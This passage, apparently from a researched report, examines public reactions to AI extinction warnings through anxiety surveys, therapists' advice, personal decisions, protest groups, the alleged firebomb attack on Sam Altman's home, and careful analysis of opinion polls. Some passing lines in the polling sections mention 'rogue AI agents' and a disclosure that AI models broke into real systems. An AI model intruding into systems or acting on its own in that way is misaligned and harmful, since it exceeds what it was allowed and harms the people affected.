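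In Saudi Arabia, *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) reported a more alarming figure, with 96% of participants fearing death in connection with AI. The researchers added the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement in a general questionnaire about existential anxiety, including "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." Someone who fears death for any reason might well agree with that statement, which doesn't say that AI will cause death.

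The other results also suggest that the questionnaire didn't work. More than four fifths of the 300 participants answered "no" to "I know life has meaning". The added words may have confused them, or somebody may have recorded the answers the wrong way round. The researchers recruited participants through social media in the second half of 2023, and nearly half of the participants had not heard of recent AI such as ChatGPT. The 96% is not a usable estimate of how many people fear extinction by AI.

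Companies that sell therapy also publish figures. Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026), which appeared on the websites of local American broadcasters two weeks after Coxon's post, said that roughly one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety. Thriveworks employs therapists, two of whom the article quotes on how to cope, and it gains if readers decide that their unease needs treatment. The figure may still be accurate, but Thriveworks linked it to a long list of troubles, including job security, privacy, climate change, unwanted AI features and customer-service chatbots, so it doesn't show how many people fear extinction. National polls by organisations that don't sell therapy are a better guide to how common concern about AI is.

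### Advice, and what is wrong with it

Clinicians mostly advise people to limit how much they read about AI and to act on what they can control. Jo suggested choosing a few reliable sources, setting a time limit and not searching before bed or when already anxious, because people who search for reassurance keep finding catastrophic news. Justin Matthews would let clients research AI out of curiosity but not out of fear. Jenny Matthews recommended that people with tight chests or trouble breathing name five things they can see, four they can feel, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste. Foose suggested tidying a drawer, and Wright recommended seeing friends and trying out a free chatbot.

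Some of this advice suits people who fear for their jobs better than people who fear extinction. Using a chatbot may reassure someone afraid of falling behind, but a good experience with Claude is not evidence about superintelligence. Jo also recommends teaching patients about AI, because people who know more about it tend to have less AI anxiety. This is unsurprising, since more than a third of the usual AI anxiety scale measures fear of learning AI. However, according to Marks, the most senior employees at Anthropic are the most worried.

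The more serious objection is that therapists may treat an accurate belief as a symptom. One treatment Jo recommends is cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to examine and revise their anxious thoughts and to correct errors such as "overestimation of probability". In Jo's example, the patient replaces the thought that AI will take over the whole job with the thought that it may automate some tasks, while human judgement still matters. The thought "AI may kill my children" has no equally safe replacement. A therapist who tells a patient that 10% is far too high is disagreeing with Hubinger about AI, and probably knows much less about it than he does.

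Therapists can answer much of this, since they also treat people with fatal illnesses without pretending they are well. Acceptance and commitment therapy, which Jo also recommends, teaches people to notice a frightening thought without acting on it and to go on doing what they value. It works the same way whether or not the thought is true. The woman in New Hampshire said her mind tricks her into believing that constant worry will somehow keep her safe. That belief is wrong even if Yudkowsky is right, because her worrying does not make superintelligence any safer. Jo notes, however, that few studies have tested treatments for AI anxiety, so clinicians mostly rely on what helps with other fears.

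The objection is stronger against advice to the general public. Jenny Matthews told viewers to put their energy into what they can control "until we have more concrete, undeniable information". That advice is sensible for a person who cannot sleep, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first undeniable evidence may be the catastrophe itself, and a public that waited for it would be assuming they are wrong. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the mood to depression over climate change, in which people feel that something is very wrong but that acting would be pointless.

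Acting on what one can control can go beyond household chores. Thompson thinks people can still influence what happens with AI, and the experts in the Times article recommended taking action in private or public life. The woman in New Hampshire, whose therapist had reminded her that some things are beyond her control, uses an app called 5 Calls to ask her elected representatives for stronger safeguards on AI.

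## Life choices, protest and violence that people have tied to the warnings

The woman in New Hampshire spends only a few minutes on each call to her representatives. Other people have left university or stopped saving for retirement, and have told reporters they think AI may kill everyone. In April 2026 a young man who had written about human extinction allegedly tried to kill Sam Altman at his home.

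Some of these people make doom statements themselves or work with people who do, while others have only heard them. Researchers who act on their own forecasts show that they believe them, but only a listener's decision can show that a forecast changed what someone else did.

### Soares and his pension

In October 2026, Soares told Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, on Thompson's AI podcast, "I do not save for retirement right now." He said he still had a 401(k), an American workplace pension account, from his time at Google, but had not paid into it for a decade.

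Within two days, two technology sites reported that Soares had stopped saving for retirement. TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) ran under the line "Why save when you'll be dead?" The headline on Wilkins's article for Futurism, *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026), described Soares as "so sure we're all going to die". That overstated his certainty. Both articles also quote him as saying that he doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, and Wilkins put his estimate at just "over 50 percent" for the next ten years.

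The word "stopped" is also misleading. If Soares last paid in ten years ago, he decided around 2016, so ChatGPT and later events can't have prompted the decision. The idle account is weak evidence that he doesn't save, because Americans can't keep paying into a former employer's 401(k). His own statement that he does not save is better evidence.

A chance of extinction slightly above one half would not make saving pointless. Suppose a woman of 35 puts away $1,000 for 30 years and earns 5% a year above inflation:

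if she lives to retire: $1,000 × 1.05³⁰ ≈ $4,320

if she has a 50% chance of living to retire: 0.5 × $4,320 = $2,160 on average

She can still expect more than twice what she put in. That expected amount drops below $1,000 only if she thinks her chance of dying first is above about 77%. MIRI's leaders give a figure of more than 90% if governments do not act, which is above that threshold. Soares may also have had less to save, since he took a job at a third of his former salary in 2014, and he may think money does more good now, while it could still help prevent a catastrophe.

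Some of the people who wrote to François Chollet had stopped saving because they expected AI to make everyone rich, so people who stop saving for retirement are not necessarily afraid of AI.

### Leaving MIT

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later dropped out. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes. She thought the way companies were working towards AGI would end in human extinction in a large majority of scenarios. Landymore retold her story for Futurism under the headline *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, which was firmer than Blair's own "might".

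She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the one-sentence statement of 2023, and has no plans to go back to her degree. She left for a job in the field, unlike someone who drops out in despair. A student who wants to work on AI safety and thinks there is little time left has a reason to start early, even if she thinks the danger is fairly low.

Landymore attributes her decision to a belief about AGI, but she does not say how she came to hold it or name a book, researcher or interview that persuaded her. She very probably knew the public warnings, given where she went to work.

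Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been active in the university's AI safety club, gave Forbes a different argument for leaving college early. If AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, he said, each year at college takes a year off a short career. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six. This argument would hold even if AI were safe. A count of students who left university "because of AI" would therefore include both Blair, who feared for her life, and students who left for Jurković's reason.

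Gary Marcus told Forbes that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely and that extinction was far-fetched. If he is right, Blair gave up her degree over a remote danger, though she found work she cares about.

### People outside the field

Laypeople who changed their lives and name a doom statement as the cause are much harder to find. The closest case is the content writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who named Hinton and Yudkowsky.

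In Marie Claire's *How Do You Plan for a Future You Fear?*, a British writer in her thirties wrote that she paid nothing into a pension for several years while self-employed, partly because she found it difficult to believe she would ever get to enjoy one. Her reason is close to Soares's, but her dread came from the climate crisis, politics, the pandemic and violence against women, and she mentioned AI as a threat to people's work. She also lives in London and can't seem to save any money. An editor could have run the same facts as a story about AI doom if she had mentioned AI first and the rent last.

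Decisions about children are even harder to tie to the warnings. One forum user asked, in *Is the AI timeline too short to have children?*, whether a child's happiness would be "fundamentally false" without a future to hope for. The parent of a toddler replied that children's joy comes from books and games and has nothing to do with what happens later. The parent also thought the question reflected much the same mood as people saying they don't want children because of climate change. The exchange shows that some people who follow the debate about AI take the question seriously. Couples who put off having a child usually have several reasons, such as housing and money, and many never have to tell anyone which one decided it.

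Young people in general tend to worry about work. The New Republic's *OK, Zoomer* drew on months of conversations with dozens of people born between 1997 and 2012. Most were what the reporters called "AI Adaptors", who use chatbots selectively, often because they have to, and try to learn skills that a machine can't replace. They feared that nobody would need them. The reporters did not choose these people at random, so "most" is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the dropouts in other stories may not be typical.

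### Protest

Stop AI, a separate group from PauseAI, wants companies to stop developing advanced AI. People who join either group have usually taken some version of the warnings seriously, so protest is the reaction most clearly linked to statements of doom. It is also the reaction that MIRI and many others who issue the warnings hope for. PauseAI's American branch demonstrated on Capitol Hill in the spring of 2026.

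Asked about a 20-year-old from Texas who had posted on PauseAI's public chat server, the group's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told CNN that it exists to give people "a peaceful, democratic path to act on concerns about AI". KRDO, a local broadcaster, carried the report.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The authorities say Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco early on 10 April 2026, setting an outer gate alight. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt.

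Police found a document on the man accused of the Molotov cocktail attack on the OpenAI CEO's home. In it, he called for the killing of AI executives and their investors and admitted trying to kill the CEO, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that the federal complaint also cites his writing about AI's supposed risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* cites earlier online posts in which he called AI development "a race to the grave". In the months before the attack, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". He posted on the PauseAI server as "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's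 *Dune* novels.

He faces two sets of charges.

| | Charges | Possible sentence |
|---|---|---|
| State of California | attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard, attempted arson, attempted criminal threats | 19 years to life |
| Federal | attempted destruction of property by means of explosives | 5 to 20 years |
| Federal | possession of an unregistered firearm, which in federal law can mean a firebomb | up to 10 years |

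A state judge held him without bail on 14 April, and his public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime, at best" (Gold, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*, CNN, 2026). On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges, and the judge agreed to Ward's request for a mental health evaluation (*Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, AP, 2026). In June the police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and were considering whether she had helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, SFist, 2026).

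At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces ordinary prosecution with treatment. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now. She said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment. The judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

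### Fear, illness and rhetoric

Prosecutors and the defence disagree about why he did it. The FBI's acting head in San Francisco called the attack planned and targeted. The U.S. attorney said his office would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the attack was meant to change public policy or coerce officials, so his opinions about AI could affect how severely the government prosecutes him. Ward blames a mental health crisis. She told a court that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. A prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report (Courthouse News). His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had only recently become unwell.

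These accounts are compatible. A person in psychosis can still plan, and his obsessions often come from what people around him are talking about. Ward herself said her client had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI.

Within days of the attack, The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) said in its headline that fear of extinction had "likely" driven the suspect, and Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called him an "AI doomer". The Decoder's headline is a fair reading of what he wrote. "AI doomer" is also the usual label for Soares and Yudkowsky, so it groups a man accused of attempted murder with people who reject what he allegedly did. Yudkowsky had ruled out desperate acts that break ordinary ethics in his 2022 post, and the force he called for in TIME was to be used by governments enforcing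 a treaty.

Some commentators online called the suspect a PauseAI activist. PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) and wished Altman and his family safety. It said the suspect had joined its open server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as "ambiguous". Stop AI said he had asked on its forum earlier in the year, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?", and stopped posting when told yes. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both groups said he had never been a member. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that warns about AI, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

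An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed "a good faith debate" and said there was no place for violence against anyone, whichever side they were on. According to eWeek, Altman thought the fear of AI was justified.

The groups' replies establish that they did not send or encourage him, but the warnings may still have influenced him. He had certainly seen doom statements during his two years on a server devoted to the danger of AI, and he repeated their central claim in his own writing. Stop AI's rule against talk of violence was sensible, but a ban also ends the conversation in which somebody might have argued with him.

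People who blame the rhetoric argue that it makes violence look like self-defence. If a few executives really are about to kill everyone, a listener may conclude that any means of stopping them is justified. That conclusion is wrong even if the premise is true, because several companies are racing, and an attack on one chief executive leaves the others building, with more public sympathy than before. This is part of why Soares and Yudkowsky ask for a treaty. But a seriously ill listener may not follow the argument that far, and the people who warn cannot choose their listeners. Millions had heard the same warnings by April without attacking anybody, which suggests that the warnings are at most one cause among several. They might still have been a necessary cause, since without them the attacker might have fixed on another target or on none, and no trial will be able to settle that.

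The practical question for speakers is whether they say plainly, in the same breath as the danger, that violence would not reduce it.

### Who gets written about

Someone judged each of these cases to be newsworthy. Reporters covered an MIT student who left because she feared she might not live to graduate, but they would not have covered a classmate who watched the same interviews, worried for an evening and handed in his coursework.

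A striking reaction can therefore be very rare and still get heavy press coverage. Suppose one student in 10,000 drops out for fear of AI. In a country with 15 million students, that makes 1,500 dropouts, enough for several profiles a day for a year. If the share were one in a million, there would be 15 dropouts, and reporters could still find one to profile. Blair's profile would be the same in either case, so it shows that the reaction occurs but not how often.

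After Coxon's resignation, The Indian Express editorial *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* claimed that most people responded to the threat by asking what all the fuss was about, since they already lived with nuclear weapons and rising seas and AI would have to "get in line". The editorial cited no figures for this. It also compared these people to a smoker who knows the harm and keeps smoking, which suggests that people who shrug off the warnings may still believe them.

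## What opinion polls measured

In September 2026, one pollster reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, though The Indian Express thought most people had shrugged at that month's warnings. Polls include people who never post in a forum or see a therapist, so they are the best evidence of how common a view is. But pollsters have asked about extinction in many ways, and the answers vary more with the question than with the year.

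### Concern about the end of the human race

YouGov, which surveys members of its own online panel, has the longest record. Since April 2023 it has asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the first poll, taken within days of the open letter and the TIME article, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned.

Some people objected that an earlier question in the poll, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", had primed respondents. YouGov ran a second poll that month with the questions in a different order. YouGov first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, listed AI alongside eight other threats, and asked people how concerned they were about extinction by AI only if they had not called it impossible. The share who were concerned was again 46%.

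| Dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned | Very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | 19% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% | 18% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | 18% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% | not reported |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% | 16% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% | 18% |

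The November 2023 figures come from YouGov (2023), and the low of 36% comes from Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* Another poll that year found 39% (YouGov, 2024). YouGov (2025) confirms the 43% for June 2025 and gives 37% for March 2025. The latest row is from YouGov (2026).

Americans were about as concerned in the spring of 2026 as they had been three years earlier, with a dip in between. The dip is too deep to be an accident of sampling. Each of the small polls has a margin of error of about 3.8 points, and the margin on the difference between two of them is larger than either:

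√(3.8² + 3.8²) ≈ 5.4 points

The rise from 36% to 45% is well outside that.

Doom statements do not explain this pattern very well. YouGov first asked the question in April 2023, so there is no earlier poll to compare with the 46% and measure the effect of the open letter or Yudkowsky's article. Over the next seven months, Hinton left Google and hundreds of experts signed the statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, yet concern did not rise. Concern rose in the first half of 2025, before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. Their tour fell between the last two polls in the table, which differ by only two points.

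The book may still have persuaded many people. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so persuading a million of them would raise the figure by 0.4 percentage points, too little for a poll of 1,100 people to detect.

### What "concerned" covers

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, noticed in 2023 that people could take YouGov's question to be about how probable extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. The organisation therefore asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 72% worried little or not at all and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. In the same month, YouGov found that 46% were concerned about the end of the human race.

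Other answers in YouGov's second poll support this reading. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, though probably far fewer seriously worry about one. AI came fifth of nine threats, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

Concern about AI looks much rarer when people have to choose among dangers. In August 2025 YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three of the likeliest causes of human extinction. Only 16% picked robots or AI, while 55% picked nuclear war and 2% picked aliens. In a YouGov poll seven weeks earlier, 43% had said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Both answers can be honest, because people can be concerned about many dangers but could pick only three.

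Pollsters also decide how strong a worry must be to count. In a YouGov survey for Anthropic, Americans flagged which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated each on a five-point scale. The survey counted anyone who answered 2, "somewhat worried", or higher as worried. Nearly 52,000 people took part in late 2025, and job loss was the most common fear, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*.

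The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat. It would be wrong to set this beside YouGov's 45% from the spring and conclude that fear had risen by 28 points. YouGov lets people click "not sure", and 18% did. Quinnipiac's interviewers work by telephone, and only about 2% of the people they reached had no answer. Counting only people who gave an opinion narrows the gap:

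YouGov, spring 2026: 45 ÷ (45 + 38) ≈ 54%

Quinnipiac, September 2026: 73 ÷ (73 + 25) ≈ 74%

Some of the remaining 20 points probably comes from the wording, since far more things "could potentially threaten" human survival than "will cause the end" of the human race. Some may be a real change in opinion after a summer of rogue AI agents and Coxon's resignation. Nobody can tell how much each contributed, because Quinnipiac had not asked the question before.

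### How likely people think it is

In late October 2025, Yahoo and YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely they thought several predictions were, and 53% called it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports that in the same poll 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% that it would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it. These two predictions seem to conflict, but the percentages add up to 124, so at least 24% of the sample must have called both likely. Many of these people were probably reacting to each statement separately, though the two can be reconciled if "advanced" means something other than intelligent.

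In an online poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 adults how great a risk they thought AI posed to humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which adds up to 63%. The headline of Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) is based on this poll.

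The labels cover a wide range of beliefs. Hubinger, whose estimate was a little over 10%, could reasonably have chosen "moderate" or "significant". The 17% of respondents who chose "almost certain" were closer to Yudkowsky's view and much more pessimistic than the typical machine-learning researcher.

One poll came close to testing a doom statement itself. Between 29 May and 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) and The Economist showed Americans five statements about AI without naming their authors, who included Pope Leo XIV and Sam Altman. One was Yudkowsky's claim that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. It was by far the least popular of the five, with 22% agreeing and 50% disagreeing. The question doesn't support YouGov's conclusion that most Americans do not see AI as an existential threat. Someone who thinks superintelligence would have a 30% chance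 of killing everyone sees it as a terrible threat, but should still disagree with Yudkowsky's claim that everyone will die.

### Belief and priority

The same week The Argument, the magazine that had called Yudkowsky and Soares's book the scariest of the year, polled 3,008 registered voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. From these three figures it is possible to work out how much the belief affects the priority:

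believe extinction is likely and rank AI in the top two: 27 − 25 = 2% of voters

share of believers who rank it: 2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7%

share of everyone else who rank it: (6 − 2) ÷ (100 − 27) ≈ 5.5%

Voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to call it a top issue, and rounding could easily account for the difference.

"Don't care" in the headline claims more than the question measured, since a voter can care a good deal about the third item on her list. The result is still strange, because if a doctor told 27% of voters that they would probably die of a particular disease, more than 7% of them would mention it. Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thought the danger would stay theoretical for people until they saw it in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. He compared it to abortion, where polls had not shown how badly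 the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened.

Other explanations are possible. The question set no deadline, so some voters may have been thinking of the distant future. Others may have given the answer little thought. Some may have believed it completely but thought politicians could do nothing about it, which would lower AI's place in the ranking. The Argument's figures are consistent with all three explanations.

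The Argument asked its question before the attack on Hugging Face and before Coxon's post. If agenda-setting works as researchers describe it, the 6% should have risen in September, when AI led the news, even among voters who thought Coxon was talking nonsense. Asking the question again would test this directly.

### Why the figures do not make a trend

A reader who collected the headline results in order of date could draw an alarming graph.

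| Fieldwork | Pollster | What people had to say | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | extinction by AI within 10 years is at least moderately likely | 9% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | the same, within 50 years | 22% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | AI is at least somewhat likely to end humanity, no time limit | 44% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | it is likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
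| May–June 2026 | The Argument | it is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 | Politico/Public First | at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

On that graph, the share of Americans who expect catastrophe halves in the seven months before June 2026, then more than doubles by September. Nothing in the winter's news explains the fall. The Argument polled registered voters and Yahoo polled all adults, but the difference in wording probably matters more. Someone who expects AI to wreck our way of life without killing everyone could agree that it will "destroy humanity" but not that humans will "go extinct."

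The first three rows show how much the results depend on the question asked. In a single month, when opinion can't have changed much, the share ranged from 9% to 44%. Most of that spread comes from the time limit in the question. Rethink Priorities also asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, and just 4% chose AI.

Small changes in wording sometimes have little effect on poll results. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% with the bare question, 61% when it cited the open letter's fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. Rethink Priorities found 51% support with a more neutral text. In every case, more people supported a pause than opposed it.

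Answers to questions about extinction seem less stable, perhaps because people have thought about the subject less. The order in which people consider dangers also affects their answers. When YouGov asked in 2023 about the end of the human race from any cause, 43% were concerned, fewer than the 66% concerned about nuclear weapons alone. This is logically inconsistent, since the end of the human race from any cause includes its end by nuclear war. YouGov attributed the result to the conjunction fallacy, a bias that makes a specific story seem more probable than a general one that includes it. Naming AI in a question may raise concern slightly in the same way. In a more recent survey, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly below its latest figure for AI.

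Our World in Data wrote that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, and that most surveys cover a single moment. Polls can show a change in opinion only when the same pollster repeats the same question with the same kind of sample.

### Before and after 8 September

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos had been asking Americans since March 2026 whether AI was having a positive or negative effect on society. The share who said negative was 36% in August and 39% in a four-day poll that ended on 20 September, 12 days after Coxon resigned. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, called 39% the highest share yet.

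The September sample was 1,277 adults. If the August sample was the same size, the margin on the difference, at the usual 95% level, is:

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277) ≈ 3.8 points

The observed rise of 3 points is smaller than the margin of error on the difference between the two polls, which is about 4 points. The true change could be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. If opinion had not changed, two such polls would still differ by 3 points or more about one time in nine. Reuters gave a margin of 3 points for the September poll, slightly wider than the margin assumed here, and using that figure makes the margin on the difference 4.2 points.

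The August sample would have needed about 4,800 people for a 3-point rise to count as a change. So the poll does not show whether Americans became more negative about AI after the warnings, though it makes a 10-point jump very unlikely.

The Ipsos question was also only loosely related to extinction. Coxon said that AI was safe to use in daily life, and someone who believed his whole post could still have told Ipsos that AI's effect on society had been good so far. Even if the rise had been clear, it would have had several possible causes, including Amodei's essay and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into real systems.

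Quinnipiac also repeated a question. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released in March, reported that 55% of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In late September the figure was 53%. The March poll's margin of error was 3.3 points, so the 2-point difference is too small to show a change in opinion. This stability is notable because the six months between the polls included both the hacking news and the uproar over Coxon. The larger shift came earlier, when the figure rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%.

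On 16 September, eight days after the post, Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reported that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Pew had done the interviews in June, so the result was not a reaction to the post. The figure was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it has stayed within two points of that since. Whatever caused the one large jump happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT had come out shortly before the 2022 survey, and the open letter and Yudkowsky's article appeared between the two. Pew's next survey will be useful because the June 2026 result provides a baseline from before the post.

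YouGov reported more movement in September. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gave the results of its 18–21 September poll with The Economist, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. YouGov also polled Britons after what it called a series of warnings that week, and headlined the results *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. A rise on this question would be compatible with Quinnipiac's flat line, because people can come to see AI as more dangerous and still expect it to help them with their emails.

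### Liberals and conservatives

Pew's total stayed steady because Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026 the share more concerned than excited rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. YouGov found a similar split on extinction. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026 the share concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

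If doom statements had frightened everybody equally, both groups would have become more worried. Liberals may have been more willing to believe warnings about large companies. Or they may have been reacting to President Trump, who backs fast AI development, so that worrying about AI became part of opposing him. Both explanations can be true. Doom statements may well have more effect on an audience that already distrusts the people in charge.

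The partisan split varied by question. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) pointed out that the same share of each group, 17%, thought destruction almost certain. The groups disagreed more about what to do, with 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanting a pause.

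### Young adults

In April 2023, 60% of Americans under 30 were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. By the spring of 2026 the gap had closed, with YouGov finding 43% among under-30s and 44% among the oldest group. The fall among the young and the rise among the old are both too large to attribute to chance, even in groups of two or three hundred people.

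Clips of Yudkowsky telling young people not to expect a long life do not seem to have steadily frightened them. Using chatbots every week may have made it harder for them to take the idea of a murderous AI seriously. In the same poll, 22% of under-30s said they were excited by advances in AI, against 5% of people over 65, and slightly fewer were scared. But they had not dismissed the danger. When YouGov asked people in August 2025 to pick the most likely causes of extinction, 21% of under-30s included AI, about twice the share among over-65s.

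Young adults are becoming more worried about AI in general, however. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in June that their concern had kept rising, and linked it to jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 57% of the oldest Americans. This matches what therapists and The New Republic's reporters heard. After Coxon's post, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that views on AI did not closely follow age. Across demographic groups, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use them to harm others.

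### Hopelessness, distress and exposure

None of these polls asked people whether they felt hopeless about AI. YouGov comes closest, asking people to choose any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list that includes "hopeful" but not "hopeless". In the spring of 2026, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned", 23% "scared" and 14% "overwhelmed". Two years earlier, 22% had chosen "scared", so that share hardly changed while the book, the film and the viral clips were reaching millions of people.

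Being scared of advances in AI is also very different from being in distress. To measure distress, a poll would have to ask about sleep, appetite or work, as clinicians' questionnaires do, and then about the cause of any trouble. The best substitute is Rethink Priorities' question about daily worry, from April 2023. Its results suggested that daily worry was more closely associated with general expectations of harm than with a belief in extinction. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, asked how often people thought about AI's long-term effects on society. About half did so with some frequency, but that does not show that they were distressed.

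The other gap is exposure, because pollsters can connect a reaction with a doom statement only if they know who heard it. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, a description that fits Amodei's essay better than Coxon's post. The Politico pollsters assumed that people knew of the warnings and asked about motives. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity really believe it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products, a suspicion widely voiced online that month.

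People who know more about AI have probably heard more doom statements, and they tend to be more concerned. In late 2024, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all adults. In 2023, the figure was 63% among frequent users of AI tools and 37% among people who never used them. Jo's advice to teach anxious patients about AI is based on the opposite pattern, in which more knowledge goes with less fear, but it concerns the fear of being unable to cope with the technology. The link between knowledge and concern is equally consistent with warnings causing concern, worried people reading more about AI, or a third trait, such as youth in 2023, producing both.

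In one British poll, for the radio station LBC, Opinium did ask people about the effect of the warnings. It found that almost one adult in four had stopped using AI or was using it less because of warnings that it could one day threaten humanity. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was about a third. According to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, most of them had cut down and few had stopped.

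If that is accurate, it is the largest effect on behaviour that anyone has attributed to doom statements. But people were explaining their own behaviour, and a question that mentions the warnings can lead them to name the warnings as the reason. Someone who had started using a chatbot less in August because it kept making mistakes might well say yes in September. Company records could help test the claim. If so many Britons had really cut back, the number of messages they sent to chatbots would have fallen that month, or at least grown more slowly than in countries where the story got less attention.

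## What experiments and before-and-after surveys found

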